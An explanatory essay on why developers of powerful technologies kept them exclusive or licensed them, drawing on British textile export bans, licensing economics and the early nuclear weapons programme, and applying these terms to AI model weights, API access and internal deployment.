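# Why developers of frontier technologies kept them exclusive or let them spread, and what this implies for advanced AI

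## What it means to keep a technology exclusive

The developer of a powerful new technology can keep it, sell it, license it or give it away, and other people can steal it or work it out for themselves. A technology is exclusive while only the developer, or those the developer chooses, can make or use it. Diffusion is its spread beyond the developer by any route. Economists and historians have long studied both, largely to explain why some firms and countries grew rich before others. The subject now also attracts attention because a handful of companies build AI systems they may or may not share, and people who argue about what those companies will do often cite precedents.

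### Britain's bans on machines and artisans

Britain tried for nearly 150 years to keep its textile machinery at home. *Damming the Flood* (David Jeremy, 1977), the standard history of the policy, lists statutes passed between 1695 and 1786. They banned the export of machines, tools and designs, and restricted the movement of the artisans who built and ran the machines. The laws were partly a response to France. According to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, the French government used an Englishman, John Holker, to collect British tools and samples and to lure workmen across the Channel. In 1825 the people of Nottingham petitioned Parliament to keep the ban on exporting machines because of the "immense advantages" of exclusive possession, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

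In the most famous leak, Samuel Slater memorised Richard Arkwright's spinning frame, on which one unskilled worker could spin 96 threads at once, and took the design to Rhode Island. He had learned his trade in a water-powered mill in Derbyshire and left England in 1789, at 21, disguised as a farmer, according to the National Park Service's *Samuel Slater*. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, wrote to Slater that his firm was "destitute of a person acquainted with water-frame spinning", as quoted in Talya Housman's *Slater Mill and Rhode Island System*. Slater's mill produced its first yarn on 20 December 1790, some twenty years after Arkwright had patented the frame. By 1815 Rhode Island had 167 textile mills.

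Hansard records that in 1824 a Commons committee found it "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to stop a determined artisan from leaving. Parliament repealed the emigration laws that year but kept the ban on exporting machines. By 1841 a manufacturer could freely export steam engines and most machine tools, needed a licence for machines that prepare fibre, and could not legally export machines that spin it. People smuggled the banned machines, and in the debate printed as Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery* of 1841, Mark Philips, a Manchester MP, quoted the going premiums as 40 to 50 per cent for bulky machines, 10 to 25 per cent for small ones, and 25 per cent on average for a complete cotton mill. One exporter shipped five hundred "spiral cutters", which trim woollen cloth, as "chaff cutters" and boasted about it. Hansard reports that when William Gladstone moved the repeal of the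 ban in 1843, he called it "nugatory" in practice.

Those rates come from machine-makers who wanted the ban lifted, so the figures deserve some suspicion. But customs officers, who did not stand to gain from exports, had testified that they could hardly tell forbidden machinery from permitted machinery, according to Hansard for February 1825. Jeremy, who worked from the Board of Trade's papers, also judges the policy contradictory and unenforceable.

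It is harder to say how much the bans delayed foreign rivals. A 25 per cent smuggling premium still raised those rivals' costs, and Gladstone conceded that experience had for some time seemed to confirm the British monopoly. Hansard records that an opponent of repeal in the Lords still thought Britain could keep the advantage to itself. The law was also only one influence among several. Jeremy, in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, found that market forces and technical constraints helped to decide which machines entrepreneurs around Philadelphia adopted, and when. By 1843, Gladstone estimated that the ban was worth at most half of one per cent on the price of British goods. Meanwhile, Belgian machine-makers, whom the ban sheltered from British competition, had raised their exports from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in the boom year of 1838.

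### The idea, the product, the know-how and the inputs

Before Slater arrived, Brown and his partners had bought machines based on Arkwright's design but, according to the New England Historical Society, could not get them to work. They had the product but lacked the know-how. A developer can share either one while keeping the other exclusive. It can also share or keep the idea (that the technology is possible, and roughly how) and the scarce inputs needed to make it, such as special materials or equipment.

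Much know-how is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot get from drawings and documents. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied physicists who were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had first run the device in 1968, kept it secret for two years and then announced it. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Yet everyone who worked from written articles alone failed, as Collins recalled in *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* (Physics Today). Visitors to a working laboratory saw that a metal frame held the heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. People who had only the circuit diagram put the capacitor on the bench, which made the connecting lead too long for the laser to fire.

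*Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, by Michela Giorcelli and Bo Li (2026), measures the same difference. In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped China build heavy industry by supplying machinery and blueprints and by training Chinese engineers and technicians. Because the programme was running late when the two governments fell out in 1960, some steel plants had received both machines and training, some had only the machines, and some had nothing. The three groups had been on similar paths beforehand, so the comparison is fair. Machines alone raised a plant's performance for about six years, but the advantage then shrank and was no longer detectable after 20 years. Plants that had also received training were about 20 per cent ahead of the machines-only plants within 20 years and about 50 per cent ahead after 40. The study shows that the benefit of the machines faded without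 know-how, but it cannot measure the effect of know-how alone, because no group received training without machines.

Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, writes in the magazine Asterisk that knowledge of how to build a nuclear bomb spread quickly, while highly enriched uranium and plutonium remained the limiting factor. Michael Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, concludes more generally that governments find physical assets much easier to control than non-physical ones. But building a bomb also takes know-how. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if designers stopped designing and trained no successors, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the weapon.

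Even someone with all four may earn little, because making money from an invention also takes complementary assets such as factories, capital, staff, customers and permits. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), the mathematician Charles Babbage quoted witnesses who thought French cotton mills would trail British ones even with identical machines, because the French mills lacked capital and divided the work less well.

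### How a technology gets out

A sale transfers the product, and can unintentionally transfer expertise too. Babbage reported that London machine-makers charged foreign customers 5 to 25 per cent extra, partly because a complicated machine needed one of their best workmen to set it up, and he might accept a job abroad. A licence gives the buyer the right to make the product, usually with drawings and advice. Large buyers sometimes insist on a second source, a rival licensed to make the same part, so that they do not depend on one supplier. A state can also give a technology to an ally or supply it on credit, as the Soviet Union did with China. Publishing a technology in effect gives it to everyone.

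The remaining routes do not need the developer's consent. People can leak or steal the technology, as Slater and Holker did. They can also try reverse engineering, which means working out how to make a product by studying a specimen. Babbage imagined a manufacturer in a poor country who examines a rival's cloth for signs of a better method and usually learns nothing. The manufacturer then writes letters, tries to visit the factory and questions its workmen, some of whom deceive him. Even with perfect drawings, he cannot build the machines as cheaply or as well. The last route is independent rediscovery, in which a second party reaches the same result without access to the first party's work, so guards and locks cannot prevent it.

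A ban on exporting a product can push the know-how abroad, as Britain's ban on exporting machinery did. According to a petition in Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery* of 1826, foreign agents recruiting artisans in Manchester said they would stop if they could buy the machines. Philips made a similar argument in Hansard, that an English inventor could patent a forbidden machine on the Continent but could not ship it there, so he had to open a factory abroad or sell the patent to a foreigner and supply the drawings, probably with a smuggled model.

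### Wanting to keep it and being able to

Britain wanted exclusivity but could not enforce it. A technology can also stay exclusive because countries that could copy it choose not to. About two dozen countries keep some capacity to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Robichaud argues that this is chiefly because most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against the bomb. Slow diffusion therefore doesn't prove that a technology's developers guarded its secrets well.

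The developer does not always decide whether a technology stays exclusive. British machine-makers wanted to export their machines, but many cloth manufacturers wanted to stop them, and Parliament sided with the cloth manufacturers for decades. An export control, a state's legal limit on sending goods, software or know-how abroad, can stop a firm from selling to foreign customers even when it wants to. A firm may also favour its own country without any law. Babbage observed that a machine-maker offers a new machine first to his nearest and best customers. A technology can also be exclusive to a country rather than to one firm. Britain tried to keep mechanical spinning within its borders, where many competing firms used it. Hoarding is narrower, and means that a developer uses a technology itself while refusing to sell, license or publish it.

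### Measuring a lead

A lead is the time by which a developer is ahead of the next party able to do the same thing, so its length depends on what counts as the same thing. A British jet engine ran on a test bench in April 1937, a few months before a German one, but a German jet aircraft flew 21 months before a British one. Matching a product is also easier than matching its price. Gladstone estimated in 1843 that foreign manufacturers could get machines as good as the British ones for 20 to 30 per cent more.

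Leaders also keep improving their technology. One of Babbage's witnesses said that a cotton manufacturer who had left Manchester seven years earlier could not survive against the men who had stayed, unless his knowledge had kept pace. Babbage thought that a lead of two or three years let a manufacturer recover enough of his outlay to undercut his imitators. But leaders can badly misjudge their lead. A 1949 US intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, and Robichaud notes that the Soviet test came only months after the report.

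The table gives the first working result and the first one by an outsider for four technologies of the twentieth century.

| Technology | First success | First outside success | Main route out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | Espionage, alongside Soviet research |
| Public-key cryptography (secret messages without a key agreed in advance) | GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, 1970–73 | Stanford and MIT, 1976–77 | Independent rediscovery, then publication |
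| Jet engine | Britain, 1937 | Germany, 1937 | Independent invention; later a gift to the United States and a sale to the Soviet Union |
| Transistor | Bell Labs, United States, 1947 | A Westinghouse subsidiary in Paris, 1948, by independent invention | Licence, from the early 1950s |

None of these leads lasted much more than six years. But the first success outside the original developer is a single working example, which is little evidence of who could then make the technology well or in quantity.

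### The same terms applied to AI

A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model, so the weights are the product. The staff who train models have the know-how, and the scarce inputs include advanced chips. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download the weights. Outsiders can then run and modify it, but this does not give them the know-how to train the next one.

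The developer can instead offer API access, which lets customers use the model over a network while the developer keeps the weights, much as a spinner can sell yarn and keep the machine. Babbage's imitator usually learned nothing from his rival's cloth, but an AI model's outputs reveal more. In distillation, someone trains one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, whether or not outsiders can also use it. A company that deployed its best model only internally would be hoarding it.

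The questions about highly capable AI are then whether its developers will want to keep it exclusive, whether their governments will let them choose, and how long they could keep it exclusive if they tried.

### The danger in choosing cases

Someone who picks the cases can draw almost any conclusion from history. Failed secrets are easier to find than kept ones, because a leak leaves evidence such as seized goods, inquiries and a rival's factory, while a kept secret may leave none. GCHQ's work on public-key cryptography stayed secret until 1997, so a list of kept secrets compiled before then would have omitted it. A collection of famous leaks therefore makes leaks seem more common than they are.

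A few early cases can also mislead. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making nuclear weapons once it was physically able to. Three countries had them at the time, and most forecasters expected many more to follow. The opposite mistake is to reason from the bomb alone. Robichaud calls it the exception among the inventions of the 1940s; radar, jet engines and computers all spread around the world.

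People who retell a historical case also simplify it to fit the lesson they draw. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Unstable Diffusion* (2025) uses the textile bans to suggest that Britain lost its lead by protecting it, and presents machinery as easy to keep in the country and knowledge as hard to keep there. But machinery was smuggled out of England so routinely that the shipments could be insured, at a rate of 30 to 40 per cent according to testimony that Babbage cites. Vermeer is more open about how he selected his cases. He chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering as analogues for AI because influential people were already invoking them and because they differ from one another, and he grants that none is a perfect match.

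The four technologies in the table spread by different routes, which guards against the crudest form of the error. But all are famous mid-twentieth-century inventions whose histories eventually became public, so they are poor evidence of how often a force decides the outcome, though they can show how it works. Better evidence of frequency comes from laws and court orders that imposed secrecy or licensing on many inventions at once, and from industry-wide surveys.

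## Economic theory: when a developer gains by keeping, licensing or selling

Economists have modeled when a developer earns more by keeping an invention than by licensing or selling it. Their models show which facts about a technology ought to matter, such as how easily a buyer could copy it and who owns the factories, but they cannot show how often each outcome occurs.

### Why ideas are hard to sell

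In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) explained why information is hard to sell. Buyers cannot tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have no need to pay. Suppose a chemist finds a way to make a dye at half the usual cost. No manufacturer will pay much for a recipe it hasn't read, and one that has read it can use it without paying. Arrow suggested that buyers might instead base their offers on the past value of similar information. The owner of an unusually good recipe would then be offered less than it is worth, and so would have a reason not to sell.

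A buyer can also copy the recipe for almost nothing and resell it, so the first sale may end the monopoly. Arrow concluded that without legal protection the owner can keep a monopoly only by being the only one to use the information. But the owner may be worse at using it than others, and the secret still leaks because productive use reveals part of it and employees change jobs.

A patent that courts enforce removes much of the problem, because the owner can show the invention to a buyer and still forbid its use. The owner may then have no reason to keep the invention to itself. Suppose many competing firms make a product for 10 a unit, and an outside inventor finds a way to make it for 9. The inventor can charge them a royalty of up to 1 a unit, since above that they would go back to the old method. If the invention instead cuts the cost to 2, and a monopolist using it would charge 7, the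 inventor can set the royalty at 5. Competition then brings the price to 7, and the inventor collects the whole monopoly profit without making the product.

Arrow's argument implies that owners will use unprotected information themselves and license protected information. It assumes that copying is easy and that a buyer must see the information to judge it. Tacit knowledge weakens both assumptions. When written instructions are not enough, as with the laser that Collins studied, a seller can describe the technology freely and charge for help. A seller can also sometimes prove that a method works by showing the results. The problem of disclosing information to buyers is worst for inventions that a competent stranger could use after reading about them once.

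### Who owns the factories and the sales force

Arrow mentioned only in passing that an owner may be bad at exploiting an invention. Teece built a theory on this point in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of his 1986 paper. The theory concerns complementary assets, the other things an owner needs to exploit an invention. Some are generic, such as a running-shoe factory that can make a new design with ordinary equipment and new moulds for the soles. Others are specialised, such as the repair shops Mazda needed for its rotary-engine cars.

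If the law or secrecy protects the invention well and the assets are generic, Teece expects the developer to license, because many firms can do the manufacturing and none can take the invention. The petrochemical industry comes close to this case. A firm that licenses a process often supplies the catalyst as well, and the licensee cannot work out how to make the catalyst by analysing it. If the licensee breaks the contract, the developer can stop the supply, which may force the plant to close.

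If an invention is poorly protected from copying and depends on specialised assets, the developer should build or buy those assets before imitators do. Otherwise the firms that already own them may take most of the profit. Teece's main example is the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI could not provide, and competitors could copy the machine's essential features. General Electric and Technicare already sold and serviced medical equipment. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. The failure of the scanner business drove EMI into a takeover in 1979.

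The case fits the theory, but regulation could also explain the outcome. In 1977 the US government began to require official approval for purchases of expensive medical equipment, which shrank the market just as competitors arrived. Teece also chose his cases to illustrate the framework, so they cannot test it.

Sometimes a developer gives away part of a technology to attract complementary assets that it doesn't own. IBM published technical information about its 1981 personal computer so that other firms would write software and build accessories for it. By IBM's count, there were at least 3,000 such products by mid-1983. This openness also helped competitors sell compatible machines, and IBM lost its dominance, though Teece thinks it still earned a good return.

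Together, Arrow and Teece predict that developers should be more willing to share a technology when legal protection is strong and to keep it in-house when protection is weak.

### Licensing a competitor to reassure customers

Some developers have licensed a second supplier even though they had strong protection and their own factories, as Intel did with its early microprocessors. Two models from the 1980s explain why this can be profitable, and both start from buyers' fear of depending on a monopolist.

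*Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies* (Shepard, 1987) models a developer whose buyers worry about quality. A contract can fix the price but not the quality, so a sole supplier can promise a good product and then deliver a worse one. Buyers expect this and order less. If the developer licenses a competitor, the two must compete on quality, which makes the promise credible. Total orders rise, possibly by enough that the developer gains even if splitting production between two firms raises costs. The argument fails if buyers can write quality into the contract and enforce it, or if the developer has little monopoly power.

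Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, studied buyers who worry about later prices. Suppose a manufacturer must spend 40 redesigning its product around a new component, which would then be worth 100 to it. Once it has spent the 40, the component's developer, if it is the only supplier, can charge almost 100 and leave the manufacturer with a loss of nearly 40. A manufacturer that foresees this will not redesign its product. If the developer has licensed a competitor who will later hold the price to 50, the manufacturer gains 10 by redesigning, so it does. Licensing therefore gives the developer a share of sales that would not otherwise have happened.

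The competitor can arrive late, so the developer may still have some time as the only supplier. Farrell and Gallini found that the commitment is profitable when buyers' set-up costs are large, but that the developer can typically earn as much without it when those costs are small. In the example, a developer could offset a set-up cost of 2 with a discount on the first order, but for a cost of 40 it might have to give the component away and pay for part of the redesign.

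Both models assume that buyers look ahead and that the developer has no cheaper way to bind itself. A long contract or a good reputation might work instead. A second source is a convincing promise because the developer cannot take back the know-how once a competitor has it, but that also makes it an expensive promise if the developer later wants to be exclusive again.

### Fees against lost profits

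A firm that licenses its technology earns fees but may lose sales to the licensee. Fosfuri (2006), in *The Licensing Dilemma*, calls the gain the revenue effect and the loss the profit dissipation effect, and argues that the balance between them decides whether a firm licenses. The loss can be serious. RCA licensed its colour television technology to Japanese firms for use only in Japan, but they learned it quickly and went on to compete with RCA in the United States. *I Never Promised You a Rose Garden*, a study of licensing contracts, found that firms that licensed valuable technologies had slower growth in market share and asked for stronger payment terms. Licensing may not have caused the slower growth, because a firm that expects to lose market share anyway has more reason to license.

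Whether a developer gains by licensing also depends on how important the invention is. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *On the Licensing of Innovations*, modelled two competing producers, one of which acquires an innovation and can license it to the other for a fixed fee. They found that equally efficient firms tend to license minor innovations, but that major ones stay exclusive. A major innovation can turn its owner into a monopolist, and a monopolist usually earns more than two competitors combined, so the competitor cannot afford a fee large enough to compensate the owner.

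In Arrow's model, by contrast, the inventor willingly licenses a drastic invention, because an inventor who makes no products can charge a royalty on every unit, which keeps the price up. In Katz and Shapiro's model, the owner also sells the product, and a fixed fee does not limit the licensee's output. Whether a decisive technology spreads therefore depends partly on whether its developer also competes with the firms that want it, and partly on what sort of contract the developer can enforce.

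A developer can also earn fees from a competitor that might otherwise spend money inventing its own version. According to *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation* (Gallini and Winter, 1985), licensing can save that expense, and the two firms can share the saving. A competitor that would otherwise spend 60 on a substitute may pay up to 60 for a licence. A developer that expects independent rediscovery soon therefore has less to protect by keeping its technology exclusive, and has a competitor willing to pay for a licence.

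### A worked example

These forces conflict, and a simple calculation shows which is stronger. Suppose a tool is useful in ten industries. The developer earns 50 a year in each industry where it uses the tool itself and 30 a year in each industry where it licenses the tool. Licensing also costs the developer an expected 100 a year (for example, a one in four chance of losing 400), because licensees learn from the tool and may become competitors.

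If the developer has the staff and capital to run only one industry, licensing the tool to the other nine brings in 270. After subtracting the expected loss of 100, it is 170 better off than if it had kept the tool to itself. If it can run eight industries, licensing the tool to the other two brings in only 60, which is less than the expected loss, so it should keep the tool to itself.

To find the break-even point, let *k* be the number of industries that the developer can run. Hoarding earns 50*k*. Licensing the remaining industries earns 50*k* + 30(10 − *k*) − 100. The 50*k* appears in both and cancels, so licensing wins when

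30(10 − *k*) > 100, which means *k* < 6⅔.

A developer should license the tool to the other four industries if it can run six itself, but keep the tool to itself if it can run seven. The 50 is a reason only for running as many industries as it can before licensing any.

More generally, with *N* industries, a fee *f* and an expected loss *L*, the break-even point is *N* − *L*/*f*. If the expected loss doubles to 200, the break-even point falls to three and a third. If the loss is 300 or more, the developer should never license, even if it can run no industries itself and the unlicensed tool earns nothing.

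The least realistic assumption is that the loss is always 100. A developer with one industry has less business for a licensee to take than a developer with eight. If the loss were instead 15 for each industry the developer runs, the break-even point would still be six and two thirds industries, but the difference between small and large developers would be greater. A one-industry developer would gain 255 by licensing, and an eight-industry developer would lose 60.

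The number of industries a developer can run depends mostly on its complementary assets and can grow. A developer that starts with one industry and builds up to eight should license at first and stop later, but by then its early licensees may have already learned what they needed. A developer can also reach more industries by selling finished products made with the tool. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* suggests AI companies might do this.

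### When a rival licenses the same tool

Now suppose another firm has an equivalent tool and licenses it. Customers learn from the rival's tool as they would have from the developer's, so the developer suffers the expected loss of 100 whether or not it licenses its own tool. Competition also pushes the fee down from 30 to, say, 10.

A developer that runs eight industries earns 400 from them and loses 100 whether or not it licenses. It ends up with 300 if it hoards and 320 if it licenses to the other two industries for 10 each. The fees are much lower than before, but licensing is again better than hoarding because refusing to license no longer prevents any of the loss. The table shows how much more the developer ends up with by licensing than by hoarding.

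| Industries the developer can run | No rival, fee of 30 | Rival licenses too, fee of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +170 | +90 |
| 6 | +20 | +40 |
| 7 | −10 | +30 |
| 8 | −40 | +20 |

The reversal depends on the rival's tool being about as good as the developer's. If licensees would learn much more from the developer's version, licensing still adds to the loss. An extra loss of 30, for example, would outweigh the 20 in fees, and the eight-industry developer would go back to hoarding. Fosfuri gives the same caveat for a firm whose process is better than its rivals'.

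Arora and Fosfuri (1999), in *Licensing the Market for Technology*, show that two producers can push each other into licensing, even if neither specializes in it. In a textbook market with identical firms and a straight-line demand curve, a lone producer might earn 225, while two would earn 100 each, three 56 each and four 36 each. In this example, a licensor can collect all of its licensee's profit as a fee. A lone producer won't license, because two firms together earn only 200. But if two producers each own a version of the technology, either one can license a newcomer and collect 56 twice, or 112, instead of 100. The other producer bears part of the loss from the added competition, and its profit drops to 56. It can raise that to 72 by licensing a newcomer too. Both producers then earn 72, less than the 100 each would have earned if neither had licensed.

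The market for ethylene glycol, the main ingredient of antifreeze, developed much like this. Fosfuri recounts that Union Carbide, the world's largest producer, used its own process and refused to license it. Scientific Design, an engineering firm that made no ethylene glycol and so had no sales to lose, licensed a competing process to anyone who would pay. Shell both used and licensed its own, and eventually Union Carbide began to license selectively. The opposite happened in acrylic acid, where firms became more cautious about licensing once all the potential licensors were also producers with similar stakes. Fosfuri suspects tacit collusion. A small group of similar firms can apparently avoid the trap if each of them holds back from licensing.

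Fosfuri also tested the theory using data on 153 large chemical firms and 107 products from 1986 to 1996. A firm with five other potential licensors for a product licensed about 50 per cent more than a firm with none. With more than about six potential licensors, licensing fell, presumably because competition had pushed fees too low to make it worthwhile. Firms with a larger market share licensed less. Fosfuri reports a drop of about 40 per cent when a firm's share rises from 5 to 10 per cent, though the published coefficient implies a drop closer to 28 per cent.

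This evidence supports the theory, but it comes from the chemical industry, which suits the theory unusually well. Chemical patents are easier to enforce than most, and several firms often own different ways of making the same product. Fosfuri also concedes that some firms may license to make their technology the standard, which could produce a similar pattern.

### When a state decides

A
 government deciding whether to allow a technology licence may consider the foreign buyer's gain, which a firm leaves out. Suppose a licence to a foreign industry would bring the developer a profit of 30 and leave the buyer 40 better off. The firm would want to grant it. If the buyer belongs to a military rival and the government counts every gain to that rival as an equal loss to itself, the licence is worth 30 − 40 = −10, and the government should forbid it. If the buyer belongs to an ally and the government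 values the ally's gain at half its own, the same licence is worth 30 + 20 = 50. The government would then approve even a gift, because the ally's gain alone is worth 20 to it. The Soviet Union's supply of machinery to China on credit makes more sense when the ally's gain is counted than it does as a commercial deal.

Foreign suppliers matter to a state just as competing licensors matter to a firm. If another country would sell the rival an equivalent tool, the rival gains 40 anyway, and the ban's only effect is that the home country loses 30. For the ban to work, the government must persuade the other suppliers to join it.

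This reasoning depends on how much weight a government puts on a rival's gain, which nobody can observe. In the example, a weight above three quarters justifies the ban and a lower one justifies the sale, so an official can defend either. Governments also respond to lobbying, as Britain's Parliament did over textile machinery.

At home, a state may want a technology to spread further than its developer does. Arrow argued that once information exists, everyone should have it for no more than the cost of passing it on, although this would remove inventors' profit incentive. In *How to License Intangible Property* (1986), Katz and Shapiro found that a research laboratory typically has too little incentive to spread its innovation. But Arora and Fosfuri add that when many firms own competing versions of a technology, those firms may license more than is good for society. So a government can sensibly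 promote a technology's spread among its own industries while blocking its export.

Foreign governments can also push a developer to license. Teece notes that a country can stop a foreign developer from investing or selling there, leaving licensing to a local firm as the only way to earn anything from that market. The local firm then gets the technology on better terms. A country that offers only another market can claim part of the profit on its own sales, while a country with the world's cheapest factories can demand more.

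When a state blocks sales, the developer bears much of the cost. That cost is highest when the developer's advantage expires quickly, as the policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argued about US limits on who could buy the newest AI models. Firms and governments can also disagree over imports. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reported that leading figures in American AI opposed a possible ban on Chinese models, which the US government was considering partly to protect the country's lead.

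### Predictions to test

- Developers will keep easily copied ideas secret where the law protects them badly, and will license more where patents are strong.
- The fewer uses of a technology a developer can serve itself, the more it will license. As it acquires capital, staff and customers, it will license less.
- Research laboratories and engineering firms that make no products will license more readily than large producers.
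- Where copying is easy, firms that own scarce factories or sales networks will often earn more from an invention than its developer.
- A producer with no close rival will license minor improvements to its competitors but refuse them a major one.
- Developers who have refused to license will begin to do so after a rival offers something equivalent, even though fees have fallen. A developer with a clearly better version will hold out longer.
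- Second sources will be common where buyers must invest heavily before they can use a product or cannot enforce promises about quality, and rare where buyers can switch cheaply.
- Licensors that fear losing business to their licensees will demand better terms or hold back an essential input.
- States will block profitable sales to military rivals and give allies technology on terms that no firm would offer. Their bans will weaken when other countries start to sell substitutes.

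## Case history: nuclear weapons

Governments decided who would get the atomic bomb, but a few physicists tried to keep its science secret before any government took an interest.

### The physicists' pact

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction in an atom's nucleus releases particles that set off further reactions. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history drawn from the participants' papers, Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to each other. Leading British physicists disliked secrecy on principle, thought his reaction would not work and suspected that he wanted money.

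The idea attracted little notice for six years, although the Soviet physicist Lev Landau also thought of it in 1934. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, and published their discovery almost at once. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), a history written with AI in mind, reports that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer independently saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of each other.

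The chain reaction would work only if each split atom released enough neutrons. Groups led by Joliot in Paris and by Fermi and Szilard at Columbia University in New York set out to measure how many it released. Weart reports that when Szilard suggested secrecy, Fermi replied "Nuts!" The Columbia physicists sent their results to the *Physical Review* on 16 March 1939, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to delay publication. But the French group had just reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons, so Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released.

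Szilard and his friends drafted a pact. Physicists would still send papers to the journals, to prove who was first, but the journals would hold them back while laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark exchanged manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a rival group in Washington agreed. Niels Bohr went along with it, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

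Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues expected others to break the pact, which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. They would then lose the credit, and with it the money for their research on nuclear power. They also wrongly believed, because of a press report, that an American group had already announced their result. On 22 April they published an estimate of the number of neutrons. The estimate was too high, but it prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to write to their governments about uranium.

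Joliot was like a firm whose rival is about to license an equivalent tool, since he would have lost something by holding back without preventing anything. Weart thinks the pact came "within an inch of success". That seems generous, given how quickly several people had the same idea, and a pact could at best have gained some time.

A year later the physicists did manage to censor themselves, without the government's involvement. With France collapsing, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee, which withheld the sensitive ones and promised the authors eventual credit. Columbia had already held back Fermi's finding that carbon would work in a reactor. German scientists measured carbon wrongly and relied instead on heavy water, but never got enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's result might have changed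 the course of the war. But Ord notes that Soviet physicists published a correct result on carbon in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans seem to have missed it. Soviet scientists also noticed that well-known American names had disappeared from the journals, and guessed why.

### The cost of making the materials

The United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all had wartime bomb programmes, and only the American one succeeded before the war ended. It succeeded six and a half years after the discovery of fission. For the first three and a half years the American effort was small and badly run, and cost about $15 million. In the last three years the government spent more than a hundred times as much.

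Ord puts the total cost of the Manhattan Project at $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 money. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4 per cent of US GDP. In June 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people, and because so many quit, around half a million worked on it at some point. Most of them were building or running plants.

| Part of the programme | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly plants to enrich uranium | 60% |
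| Hanford, which made plutonium | 20% |
| Los Alamos and other research and development | 8% |
| Everything else | 12% |

Ord points out that the amount spent on scientists understates their importance, because they were cheap to hire but no country could quickly find more of the best. America had a large network of universities and had taken in many of the Jewish physicists who fled Hitler. Still, all five countries had capable physicists, and only the United States built the factories.

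Nobody knew beforehand how large the factories would have to be. Britain's MAUD committee estimated in July 1941 that a plant able to make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times that. A government that spent too little would lose its money and get no bomb, so one of the most valuable secrets was that a bomb was feasible. The United States revealed this at Hiroshima, and Stalin's government expanded its programme immediately afterwards.

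The findings that physicists tried to hide in 1939 would not have been enough to build a bomb, and most of what a country did need was too big to steal. But this protected the United States only from countries that could not or would not pay to build it themselves.

### Britain shares its work and is then shut out

In 1941 Britain was ahead on the theory, and it gave its work to the United States by sending the MAUD report to Washington. The head of the American uranium committee filed the report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and described the report to the physicist Ernest Lawrence. The two men's lobbying led to the large American programme.

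Once the Americans were ahead, they became less willing to share information with Britain. The US State Department's *List of papers* includes Churchill's requests of February 1943 that they resume cooperation. In August he and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement, whose text appears in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943). The two countries promised not to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell anyone else about it without the other's consent. They would exchange scientific research fully, but would share information about large plants only under special arrangements, where these would speed up the project. Churchill also let the American president decide what commercial benefit Britain would get after the war. Britain already had most of the science, but it lacked the industrial know-how that the United States was restricting.

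In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat. Few Americans knew of this. After Roosevelt died, US officials had no authenticated text and had to ask London for a photograph of it. Churchill sent one with a note, printed as *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. The British government did not publish the Quebec Agreement until 1954, in a command paper listed in the UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943).

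Such private promises did not last long in peacetime. In November 1945 President Truman signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada. When Britain asked for help with a plutonium reactor, he replied that the phrase covered only basic science, according to Arneson's State Department memorandum *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act (the McMahon Act), which banned sharing nuclear information even with close allies.

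The Americans knew that Britain, their ally, was the country most likely to build the next bomb, and did not think it was in their interest to help. American officials told the British that a plant in Britain would be vulnerable in a war and that a new agreement could upset talks on international control at the United Nations. *What's the Context?* (2022), by the UK government's official historians, adds that some Republicans wanted to discredit Roosevelt's secret deals. It also mentions a spy scandal in Canada, in which a British scientist turned out to be a Soviet agent.

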